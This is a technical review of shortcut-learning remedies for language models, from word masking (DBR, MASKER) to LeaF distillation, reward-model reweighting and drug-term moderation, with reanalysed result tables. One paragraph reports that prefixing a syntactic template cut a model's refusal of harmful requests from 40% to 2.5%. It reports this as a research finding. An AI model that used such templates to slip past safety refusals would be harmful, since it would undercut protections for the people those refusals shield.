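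Li and colleagues give one score per test and don't report how much it varies between training runs. Lyu and colleagues, who also fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and FEVER, found a spread of 1.2 points on HANS and about 0.8 on each Symmetric set. If DBR varies by similar amounts, its gains of 6.2 points on HANS and 4.1 on Symmetric 1 are probably real. But each Symmetric set has only 712 pairs, so the 4.1-point gain is about 29 pairs. Scores on some other tests vary much more. Lyu and colleagues found a spread of 6.9 points for ordinary BERT on a word-order test for models trained on SNLI.

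Soft masking beats hard masking in every row of the table. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that soft masking preserves more of each text's meaning. However, it also hides fewer words in total, which weakens the alignment loss much as a lower $\lambda$ would. Li and colleagues don't report a control that hides the selected words with the same fixed probability in every text. If that control did equally well, estimating a shortcut degree for each example would be unnecessary.

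### DBR compared with other remedies

The next table compares soft masking with six of the eight rival methods that Li and colleagues list. Learned-mixin is a version of the product of experts in which the main model learns how much to use the bias-only model's prediction for each example. "Weight masks" is the method of Meissner and colleagues, which sets some of BERT's weights to zero. Rows are ordered by accuracy on MNLI, and a dash means Li and colleagues give no figure.

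| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric 2 | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| DBR, soft masking | 84.5 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 66.4 | 90.7 | 41.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Contrastive training (DCT) | 84.2 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 68.4 | – | – |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 | 89.0 | 43.0 |
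| Weight masks | 81.8 | 68.7 | 84.6 | 64.9 | – | – |
| Example reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 | – | – |

Li and colleagues write that DBR outperforms all the other techniques on HANS and MNLI-hard. On HANS this is wrong by their own figures, since weight masks score 68.7% and reweighting ties with DBR at 68.6%. The variant of DBR that leaves very common words visible reaches 68.9%, but its 0.2-point lead over weight masks is too small to mean anything. On MNLI-hard, only one of the eight other techniques has a score, and at 76.8% it is below ordinary BERT.

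DBR more plausibly offers a good trade-off. Reweighting and weight masks match it on HANS but lose about three points on MNLI, while DBR loses none. DCT comes close, losing 0.3 points.

Li and colleagues took the scores for rival methods from other papers, which makes close comparisons unreliable. The scores for reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation come from a 2020 paper by Utama and colleagues. When Lyu and colleagues ran these three methods, they got HANS scores 1.2 to 2.8 points lower. Reweighting raises in-distribution accuracy on FEVER from 85.6% to 87.2% in Li and colleagues' table, but lowers it from 87.1% to 83.5% in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The two teams used different bias-only models, which could explain part of these differences.

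Comparing each method with ordinary training in the same paper is somewhat safer. DCT, which hides no words, gained 6.7 points on Symmetric 1 and 4.6 on Symmetric 2, compared with 4.1 and 3.3 for DBR, so it looks like the stronger method on fact verification. Its gain on HANS was also slightly larger, at 7.1 points compared with 6.2.

On PAWS, reweighting scores 15.6 points more than DBR, but its error rate on ordinary QQP pairs rises from 9.0% to 14.8%, while DBR's rises only to 9.3%. By these figures, reweighting gives more correct answers than DBR overall only if at least 26% of the pairs resemble those in PAWS. This assumes that reweighting's PAWS score reflects a better understanding of word order, not just a tendency to answer "not a duplicate" more often.

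### Why hiding words might help with word overlap

DBR improves results more on HANS and PAWS, which test for a shortcut that doesn't depend on any single word, than on the tests for single-word shortcuts. Soft masking removes 16% of the errors on HANS and 12% on PAWS, compared with 8% on MNLI-hard and 9% on each Symmetric set. Li and colleagues don't explain why DBR improves results on HANS and PAWS.

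One possible explanation is that hiding words reduces the overlap. In an invented training pair, the premise is "The museum in the old town opened last week" and the hypothesis is "The museum opened last week". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If DBR hides "museum", "opened" and "week" in the hypothesis, only two of its five words still match. The alignment loss then trains the model to give the same answer at 100% overlap and at 40%, which should make it rely less on overlap. This requires the attribution method to select words that both sentences share, and it would be easy to count how often it does.

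Alternatively, any penalty on disagreement between two versions of a text may make a model rely less on a few strong clues, whichever words are missing. The hard masking results fit this explanation fairly well. Hard masking ignores the shortcut degree and still produces 5.0 of the 6.2 points gained on HANS and 7.7 of the 8.3 gained on PAWS. It gains nothing on Symmetric 1, where particular words in the claim are the problem.

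The total score on HANS could also have risen because the model became less likely to answer "entailment". If accuracy on the entailed half stayed the same, accuracy on the other half must have risen by 12.4 points, or by more if accuracy on the entailed half fell. Li and colleagues don't report the two halves separately.

The most informative missing experiment is a run of DBR that masks three random words instead of the three with the highest attribution scores. If the HANS score stayed near 68%, the gain would not come from finding the shortcut words.

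### What random words achieve in MASKER

Moon and colleagues tested masking random words as well as shortcut words. The largest gains from their method, MASKER, came when they trained BERT on Amazon food reviews and tested it on film reviews. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0% on SST-2 and from 77.3% to 85.6% on IMDB. (In the text, they give the first gain as 75.6% to 80.0%, but 75.6% is the score of a partial version of MASKER.) Accuracy on food reviews stayed at 96.5%. In the other four combinations of training and test data, gains were 0.7 to 2.7 points.

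MASKER adds the loss for restoring keywords and the entropy penalty, and also replaces the usual output layer with a one-against-rest classifier, which decides yes or no separately for each class and can therefore reject all of them. The table shows what each part contributes. The first three columns are accuracies, with the third averaged over all six combinations. The last column gives scores for recognising reviews of unfamiliar products, where guessing scores 50.

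| Version of BERT | Food to SST-2 | Food to IMDB | Average of six | Unfamiliar products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.6 | 77.3 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| One-against-rest classifier only | 64.6 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| With restoring, random words | 78.8 | 84.6 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| With entropy penalty, random words | 79.5 | 84.6 | 85.7 | 81.5 |
| With restoring, words chosen by attention | 75.6 | 79.3 | 85.4 | 83.3 |
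| With entropy penalty, words chosen by attention | 75.8 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| Both losses, words chosen by attention | 80.0 | 85.6 | 87.5 | 85.5 |

The new classifier lowers accuracy in five of the six combinations. The exception is training on food reviews and testing on IMDB, where it accounts for about half of MASKER's gain.

With the entropy penalty, choosing words at random gives an average of 85.7%, higher than both versions that use a single loss and words chosen by attention. That is 4.4 points above the one-against-rest classifier, compared with a gain of 6.2 points for the full method.

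Moon and colleagues didn't test both losses together with randomly chosen words, so we can't tell how much the choice of words adds to the full method. With words chosen by attention, using both losses scores 2.1 points higher than using the better one alone. If the gain were the same with random words, the score would be 87.8%, slightly higher than the full method's.

Random words may work partly because MASKER uses very few keywords, only 20 for a task with two labels. If the random words are mostly rare, many texts contain none of them. The entropy penalty then trains BERT to make uncertain predictions when about 90% of a text is missing, which could be useful but has nothing to do with shortcut words.

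The choice of words matters more for recognising unfamiliar products. Restoring random words adds nothing there, while restoring words chosen by attention adds 2.8 points. This makes sense because reviews of an unfamiliar product often contain keywords of a familiar one, and a model that relies on those keywords will confidently assign the reviews to the wrong product. In Moon and colleagues' data, for example, reviews in the "Autos" class shared keywords with the "Iron" class.

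The scores from training on food reviews are averages over five runs, and some vary a lot between runs. Ordinary BERT has a standard deviation of 5.3 points on SST-2, so the 12.4-point gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The full method varies by only 1.5 points, and this stability may be useful in itself.

MASKER also helped two other encoders. Averaged over the same six combinations, it raised accuracy by 5.6 points for ALBERT and about 2.5 for RoBERTa, compared with 4.6 for BERT. RoBERTa already did much better without MASKER in the hardest case, scoring 78.5% when trained on food reviews and tested on SST-2, so stronger encoders may gain less from masking.

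Moon and colleagues compared MASKER with a residual ensemble, a method related to the product of experts. Its bias-only model is trained on keyword-heavy texts. With BERT, the ensemble averaged 83.8% over the six combinations, only a point above ordinary training, and it lost 0.7 to 2.2 points on the kind of data it was trained on. Moon and colleagues suggest that the ensemble discards keywords that are useful for the task.

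The natural language inference experiment used the telephone conversations in MNLI for training and two of its other genres for testing. In a single run, BERT's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 80.4% on letters and from 77.5% to 78.5% on face-to-face conversations. These results provide little evidence about shortcut words, because the negation shortcut works in every MNLI genre.

### Hiding words that people have confirmed as shortcuts

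Wang and colleagues hid only words that annotators had judged irrelevant to the sentiment, so they probably hid fewer words that the model needed. They trained BERT on one set of reviews and tested it on another.

| Training and test data | Nothing hidden | Hidden at test time | Hidden in training | Hidden in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| SST-2 to electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
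| Kitchen to SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen to electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics to SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics to kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |

The largest gain was 1.4 points, from kitchen reviews to SST-2. The SST-2 scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 872, the size of that dataset's development set, so this gain is probably 12 more sentences classified correctly. A score near 72% on 872 sentences has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Hiding words only at test time changed almost nothing, with a best gain of 0.11 points.

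These gains may be small because the listed words mattered little. Many of the kitchen shortcuts are brand names like "Cuisinart", which hardly ever occur in film reviews. Relying on "Cuisinart" in training may reduce a model's accuracy on SST-2 only because the model learned less about the words that do occur there.

Wang and colleagues also looked at kitchen reviews that contain a listed shortcut word. The original model and the model trained with the words hidden both got 99.15% of these right. On the reviews in this group that the original model got wrong, they report an accuracy of 0.24 for the new model. This is almost certainly a fraction, meaning 24%. The development set had 10,000 kitchen reviews, so the original model made at most 85 errors, and 0.24% of 85 is less than one review.

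The new model corrected 24% of the old model's errors, but its total accuracy was the same, so it must have made about as many new ones. Retraining the same model without masking would probably also correct some errors and introduce others. Without that comparison, the corrections can't be credited to masking.

The third experiment used the biographies in which gender predicts whether a physician is a surgeon. The aim was to reduce the difference between the model's accuracy on men's biographies and on women's.

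| Words hidden | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| At test time | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| In training | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| In both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Hiding the words in training reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.48 points to 0.86, which Wang and colleagues present as a fairer result. But the gap narrowed because accuracy for women fell by 7.1 points, not because accuracy for men improved.

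The last row presumably uses the same retrained model but hides the words in the test biographies too, and accuracy for women returns to 99.06%. The model can therefore classify these biographies almost perfectly without the hidden words. It probably does worse when they are visible because it never saw them during fine-tuning. DBR should have less trouble because it also trains on the full input.

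With the words hidden in both stages, the gap is still 4.60 points. Either other details in the biographies also reveal gender, or the men's biographies are harder to classify for another reason. Reporting results separately for female surgeons and male non-surgeons would be a better test, because a model that relies on gender should misclassify those people.

### Newer methods that leave the words visible

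Some newer methods change a model's internal representation instead of hiding words. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) tests one such method on the negation shortcut in MNLI, again with BERT-base. The method fine-tunes the model as usual, then retrains only its last layer, giving more weight to groups of examples that the model tended to get wrong. An additional loss favours components of the final vector that are necessary and sufficient for the label.

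They divided the test examples into groups by label and by whether a negation word was present, and measured accuracy in the worst group.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| Zhou and Zhu's method | 80.7 | 75.2 |
| Group-DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group-DRO, an older method, trains the model to do well on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It requires a group label for each training example, which Zhou and Zhu count as a disadvantage because such annotation is expensive. For negation, though, a short word list is enough to identify the groups, and Group-DRO then does better on both measures. A team that already knows its shortcut words could reasonably try Group-DRO before masking them.

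Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once. Their additional loss estimates necessity from the model's own predictions, not from the correct labels. If the model relies on a component that encodes "not", removing that component changes the prediction, so it can look necessary even where it is only a shortcut. The extra weight on difficult groups has to counteract this.

*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses shortcuts that involve a whole topic. If most reviews about food in the training data are positive, a model can learn to treat any mention of food as a sign that a review is positive. Hiding the word "food" wouldn't help much, because words like "pizza" and "lasagna" still reveal the topic.

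CURE adds a small network after the encoder that removes information about the topic from each text's vector. A second network is trained to reconstruct the original vector, so that the first doesn't remove too much. Further training brings the model's representation of the text close to the version without the topic. Kocak and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the topics and tested the method on reviews in which each topic was equally common among positive and negative examples.

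| Encoder | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, CURE | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 81.67 | 84.00 | 89.75 | 92.00 |
| MPNet | 79.33 | 81.50 | 89.00 | 90.75 |
| RoBERTa | 78.83 | 83.50 | 89.25 | 91.50 |

Accuracy rose by between 1.8 and 4.7 points. The ten-point gain reported in the paper's abstract applies only to RoBERTa's F1 score on IMDB, which combines the share of positive reviews the model finds with how often its positive answers are right. The test sets also seem small. All the IMDB accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/600 and all the Yelp ones are multiples of 1/400, which suggests about 600 and 400 reviews. Most of the accuracy gains would then amount to between 7 and 14 more reviews classified correctly.

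Kocak and colleagues also report accuracy gains of 0.5 to 2.3 points on in-distribution data. But CURE can be set to weaken or strengthen a shortcut, and they recommend strengthening it when the test data have the same bias as the training data. The in-distribution gains may therefore come from different models than the gains in the table.

These scores can't be compared directly with those of DBR or MASKER, because the training data and the shortcuts differ. In one of CURE's control experiments, which left out the network that protects the rest of the content, RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp fell to 79.75%, almost ten points below ordinary training. Removing a shortcut from the vector did more harm than good when it also removed useful information. Losing useful information is also the main risk of masking, which can hide words the model needs.

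CURE takes about 59 milliseconds of training per text, roughly five times the 11 milliseconds needed for ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa. DBR would take somewhat less time than CURE if it used a single gradient per text, but more if it used 100 steps of Integrated Gradients.

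## Applying the method to generative models

Li and colleagues apply DBR only to fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and leave prompted models such as Llama-2 and Mistral to future work. Each step of the method is harder with prompted models because they generate text one token at a time instead of choosing a label.

Most generative models have no MASK token, because they were trained to predict the next token rather than to fill gaps. The simplest way to hide a word from them is to delete it, which is especially risky with negation because deleting a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of the sentence.

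The output is also a sequence. For an MNLI pair, DBR compares two sets of three probabilities. A generative model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and does so again at each position of the answer. Two correct answers can differ in wording, so the natural comparison takes one fixed answer and scores it token by token under both prompts. Much of that answer follows from its own earlier words, so the effect of a hidden word may show up at only a few positions. (If the answer is a single label such as "entailment", DBR's alignment loss should work almost unchanged.)

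The biggest difficulty is that most words in a typical prompt matter. For example, one mathematics problem includes the sentence "Five containers of blueberries can be traded for two zucchinis." Hiding either number makes the problem unsolvable, but a method that hides the words with the highest attribution scores might well hide them.

### How LeaF chooses what to remove

In *Learning to Focus*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a stronger model to identify which words a weaker one should ignore. Their method, LeaF, builds on distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a large teacher. The students are LLaMA-3.2 with 1 or 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion. The teachers are versions of LLaMA with 70 billion parameters and Qwen with 72 billion.

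LeaF finds the tokens to remove as follows:

1. Keep the training problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong.
2. For each token of the prompt, measure how sensitive each model's loss is to it, using the size of the gradient. Rescale each model's values to run from 0 to 1 within the prompt.
3. Subtract the student's value $\hat g_i^{S}$ from the teacher's value $\hat g_i^{T}$ and rescale the differences in the same way. A token is a candidate if the result is at or below a threshold $\tau$:

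$$\Delta_i = \hat g_i^{T} - \hat g_i^{S}, \qquad \frac{\Delta_i - \min_j \Delta_j}{\max_j \Delta_j - \min_j \Delta_j} \le \tau.$$

4. Remove the candidates and keep the shortened prompt only if both models now answer correctly.

Here is the calculation for five tokens of an invented prompt:

| Token | Teacher | Student | Difference | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.05 | 1.00 | −0.95 | 0 |
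| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| sum | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| all | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| real | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.10, only "Note" is a candidate. Comparing two models protects words like "real", which a good solver has to use. DBR uses only one model, so it lacks this protection.

The rescaling always gives the lowest token a value of 0, so every prompt has at least one candidate, even if the two models respond to it almost identically. The formula also depends only on the difference between the models' values, so a token with 0.5 from the teacher and 1.0 from the student could qualify, although the teacher clearly uses it. The fourth step therefore has to catch many mistakes.

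That step can give a misleading result by chance, because a student that fails a problem may solve a slightly altered version for reasons unrelated to the missing token. The same concern applies to a preliminary experiment in which Guo and colleagues removed the tokens without any training. They report accuracy gains of over 20% on mathematics and over 10% on code, but they tested only problems the student had got wrong, so accuracy could only go up. Removing random tokens from the same problems would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right ones, but they report no such comparison for this experiment.

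### Training on both prompts

The student then learns from the teacher on the original prompt $X$ and on the pruned prompt $X \setminus A$, where $A$ is the removed text. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the answer $y$, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p_T(y \mid X)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid X)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{KL}\big(p_T(y \mid X\setminus A)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid X\setminus A)\big),$$

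where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

Unlike DBR, LeaF never compares the student's two predictions with each other. This matters if the selection step removes a needed word by mistake. DBR would train the model to give the same answer without the word. In LeaF, the teacher's probabilities should change when the word is removed, and the student learns to match them. However, the student also inherits any shortcut the teacher uses. If the teacher depends on a misleading word as much as the student does, their gradients won't differ and LeaF will leave the word in place.

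Guo and colleagues also prune the answers. They split a worked solution into two or three segments, treat the earlier segments as part of the prompt, and remove tokens from them that mislead the student model about what comes next. Two segments worked about as well as three.

### Results and controls

The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and three coding benchmarks.

| Student | Before distillation | Ordinary distillation | LeaF, prompts only | LeaF, prompts and answers |
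|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, mathematics | 24.96 | 33.03 | 34.40 | 34.71 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, mathematics | 44.29 | 50.29 | 51.88 | 53.21 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 42.85 | 60.38 | 62.03 | 62.54 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, code | 15.39 | 17.39 | 19.76 | 19.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, code | 27.67 | 31.89 | 33.44 | 34.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, code | 14.43 | 19.78 | 20.97 | 21.92 |

LeaF beats ordinary distillation in every row of the results table, but distillation accounts for most of the improvement in math. Guo and colleagues report an average gain of 2.41 points in math, which matches the result of taking the better of the two LeaF versions' scores on each benchmark. The version that prunes both prompts and answers gains 2.25 points.

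Each gain is small. On MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems from the MATH competition benchmark, the 3B student went from 49.0% to 52.4%, which is 17 more problems. A score near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points, and Guo and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs. Still, scores rose in all six comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Guo and colleagues also tested LeaF against a control that DBR lacks, in which they removed the same number of tokens at random. Accuracy fell below ordinary distillation on GSM8K (school word problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and rose slightly on MATH. In the MASKER experiments, by contrast, hiding random words produced much of the benefit. The difference makes sense, because removing a number can make a mathematics problem unsolvable, while a positive review can stay positive without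 a few random words. Removing the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict helped a little on GSM8K and MATH, but was no better than random removal on OlympiadBench.

It isn't clear whether the random deletions also had to pass the fourth step. If they didn't, some of the random prompts were unsolvable, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using gradients from the benefit of discarding damaged prompts. A stricter control would remove random spans and keep only the prompts that both models then solve.

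A second control concerns how much to remove at once. Guo and colleagues compared removing every candidate together with removing one unbroken span at a time, so that a prompt with three spans gives three pruned copies. These are the scores on MATH-500:

| Student | Ordinary distillation | All at once | One span at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 34.0 | 34.2 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 50.0 | 49.2 | 54.4 |

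They suspect that the problem stops making sense when everything is removed at once. Removing one span at a time also produces more training examples, which may explain part of the gain. Either way, DBR's hard masking hides three words together, and hiding them one at a time would be an easy variation to try.

The 3B student scored 54.4% here, up from 51.8% on the same test in the main experiment, which used a different training corpus. The choice of corpus therefore affects the score about as much as LeaF does.

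The best thresholds for prompts were 0.10 for the 1B student and 0.05 for the 3B one. Guo and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more easily distracted, though two models are weak evidence for a trend. They haven't tested LeaF on long texts or outside mathematics and code.

### Whether distracting tokens are shortcuts

Guo and colleagues attribute the distraction to spurious correlations in the training data, but a shortcut, as defined here, has to predict something in those data. "Not" goes with contradiction across thousands of MNLI pairs. A word like "Note" in a mathematics problem has no comparable link with the answer 42, and LeaF does not test for one. It shows only that the student is more sensitive to a token than the teacher is and that the student succeeds without it.

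Simple confusion could produce the same result. In the blueberry problem, the teacher's sensitivity is concentrated on the sentence about the exchange, while the student's is spread over the whole prompt. This looks more like a failure to find the important information than reliance on a pattern. *Less Noise, More Voice* (2026) describes a related method that prunes prompts for reinforcement learning. It mostly removes formatting symbols, template words such as "Let" and "Given", and irrelevant entities, and some of these may just be clutter rather than shortcuts.

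Another example from Guo and colleagues is closer to a shortcut. The problem requires all the roots of an equation to be real. The student model trained by ordinary distillation applied a standard inequality between averages to values that might be negative, where it doesn't hold. The model may have learned that problems of this form usually call for that inequality. The learned pattern would then link a type of problem to a method, and the misleading token would only trigger it.

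Testing whether a distracting token is a shortcut requires changing the training data. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does this for tokens that improve reasoning, such as a full stop followed by a blank line. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training texts and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. They report that such edits determine which tokens set off reasoning. A token that seems empty can therefore have a useful learned effect. If similar edits removed a distracting token's effect, that would be good evidence that the token is a shortcut.

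The distinction between a real shortcut and clutter may not matter much for improving a student, but it matters for what the student learns. The student should do better on every problem where the pattern fails if a real shortcut is removed, whereas removing clutter from one problem may teach it little about the next.

### A shortcut in the structure of a sentence

Some shortcuts in language models don't depend on any particular word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In the paper's example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning.

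To test this in a controlled experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts about pairs such as Paris and France, with a separate template for each subject area, or domain. They then asked for the same facts using either the template of the right domain or that of another one. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Wording | Example | Right domain's template | Another domain's template |
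|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Different structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

(The examples illustrate the types of change. The test sentences themselves were vaguer, along the lines of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".)

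The antonym row is the most relevant to masking. Replacing words with their opposites barely changes accuracy, so the pattern doesn't depend on any single word. If DBR hid "located", the rest of the template would still reveal the domain. The random-words row qualifies the Paris example, because nonsense usually does break the pattern in these models.

The vague wording weakens the result, though. A sentence about a "fundamental association" doesn't indicate that the answer should be a country, so the template is almost the only clue to which fact the model should supply. A wrong answer is hardly surprising when the template comes from another domain. The experiment shows that models can learn to infer a domain from sentence structure, but it is weaker evidence that structure overrides a clear question.

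The tests on finished models have a different problem, which is that Shaib and colleagues label templates by the model's own answers. A template counts as in-domain for a given text if the model answers correctly with its original wording, and as cross-domain if it doesn't. In a sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms was 0.69 for in-domain templates and 0.36 for cross-domain ones, but a close rewording of a prompt that failed will often fail too, whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that the model trained on these templates.

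The pattern may have consequences for safety. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when a template from reasoning exercises came before them. When synonyms replaced words in the template, it refused 35.7%. The synonyms left the sentence structure unchanged, so much of the effect seems to depend on the exact words.

Shaib and colleagues recommend training data with more varied sentence structures within each domain. An alignment loss could also help if it compared each text with a paraphrase that has a different structure, instead of with a masked copy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* uses such a loss for several wordings of the same prompt.

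### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. If the preferred responses tend to be longer or better formatted, the reward model can learn to score responses by their length and formatting.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, remove such cues from a copy of the preferred response. Fixed rules strip headings and bullet points, shorten repetitive passages and tone down confident phrases. For a prompt $x$, the margin between the preferred response $y^{+}$ and the rejected one $y^{-}$ is $m = R(x, y^{+}) - R(x, y^{-})$, where $R$ is the score. The usual loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ turns the margin into a probability between 0 and 1. DynaCF multiplies it by a weight:

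$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

Here $s$ is the average change in the margin when an edited copy replaces the preferred response, plus a penalty if the preference flips. If the margin is 1.2 for the original and 0.9 and 0.7 for two edited copies, $s$ is 0.4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. One weakness is that the weights depend on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary. Doubling every score would double $s$ and lower the weights without changing any preference.

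The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. In its hard part, surface cues are a poor guide to quality.

| Model | Hard, ordinary | Hard, DynaCF | Overall, ordinary | Overall, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.3 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 54.4 | 72.2 | 74.2 |

DynaCF raises the smaller model's score by 8.7 points, which is a large gain, but choosing between two responses at random would score 50%. The model is no longer misled more than half the time, though it is still not good at hard comparisons.

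Liu and colleagues also trained the 4B model directly on the edited copies as additional preference pairs, which corresponds to adding masked copies with their original labels. This training lowered the average score over three benchmarks from 74.9 to 74.4, or to 73.8 with a higher weight on the copies. They didn't try penalising the change in margin itself, which would be the closest equivalent of DBR's alignment loss.

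RM-Bench accuracy depended on when $s$ was computed. Computing it once before training gave 66.4%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training. Computing it once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%, and updating it throughout training gave 73.1%. DBR chooses its words once, using a fully trained model, so it avoids the worst effects of measuring too early, but these results are a reason to try choosing the words again during training. DynaCF takes only about 12% more compute than ordinary training.

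### Moderation classifiers

Classifiers that screen text for harmful content can use words typical of attacks as a shortcut. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests several classifiers on harmless prompts that contain such words. The Granite classifier wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard showed smaller increases. ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts, so not every moderation model relies on this shortcut, at least on this test.

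In *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation*, Song, Jang and colleagues (2025) mask the suspicious word itself. Their system, JEDIS, decides whether a word in a forum post refers to an illegal drug. This is hard to do with a list of banned words, because "speed" and "pot" have innocent meanings and new slang keeps appearing. They found sentences containing 46 unambiguous drug names, replaced each name with the MASK token, and trained BERT to distinguish the masked drug names from masked ordinary nouns. A second, small classifier uses the word's own vector and contributes at most 10% of the final score.

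| Method | Precision, Reddit | Recall, Reddit | F1, Reddit | F1, Silk Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best word list | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a prompt | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| JEDIS, masked context only | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| JEDIS, full | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

(Precision is the share of flagged words that really are drug terms, recall is the share of drug terms found, and F1 combines the two.)

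The test sentences contain none of the 46 known names, which favors a method that masks the word over word lists. JEDIS also differs from the lists in ways other than masking. The clearest evidence for masking is that giving the word's own vector more influence led to heavy overfitting and low recall.

Some sentences can't be judged without the masked word. "Oh boy do I love ___" could end in "ketamine" or "Fridays", so Song and colleagues kept the second classifier. They also tried training only on sentences whose context clearly indicates a drug. Precision rose to 0.79, but recall fell to 0.28, while training on a random sample of the same size kept recall at 0.62. Real posts are often ambiguous, and a classifier trained only on clear ones misses most of the rest.
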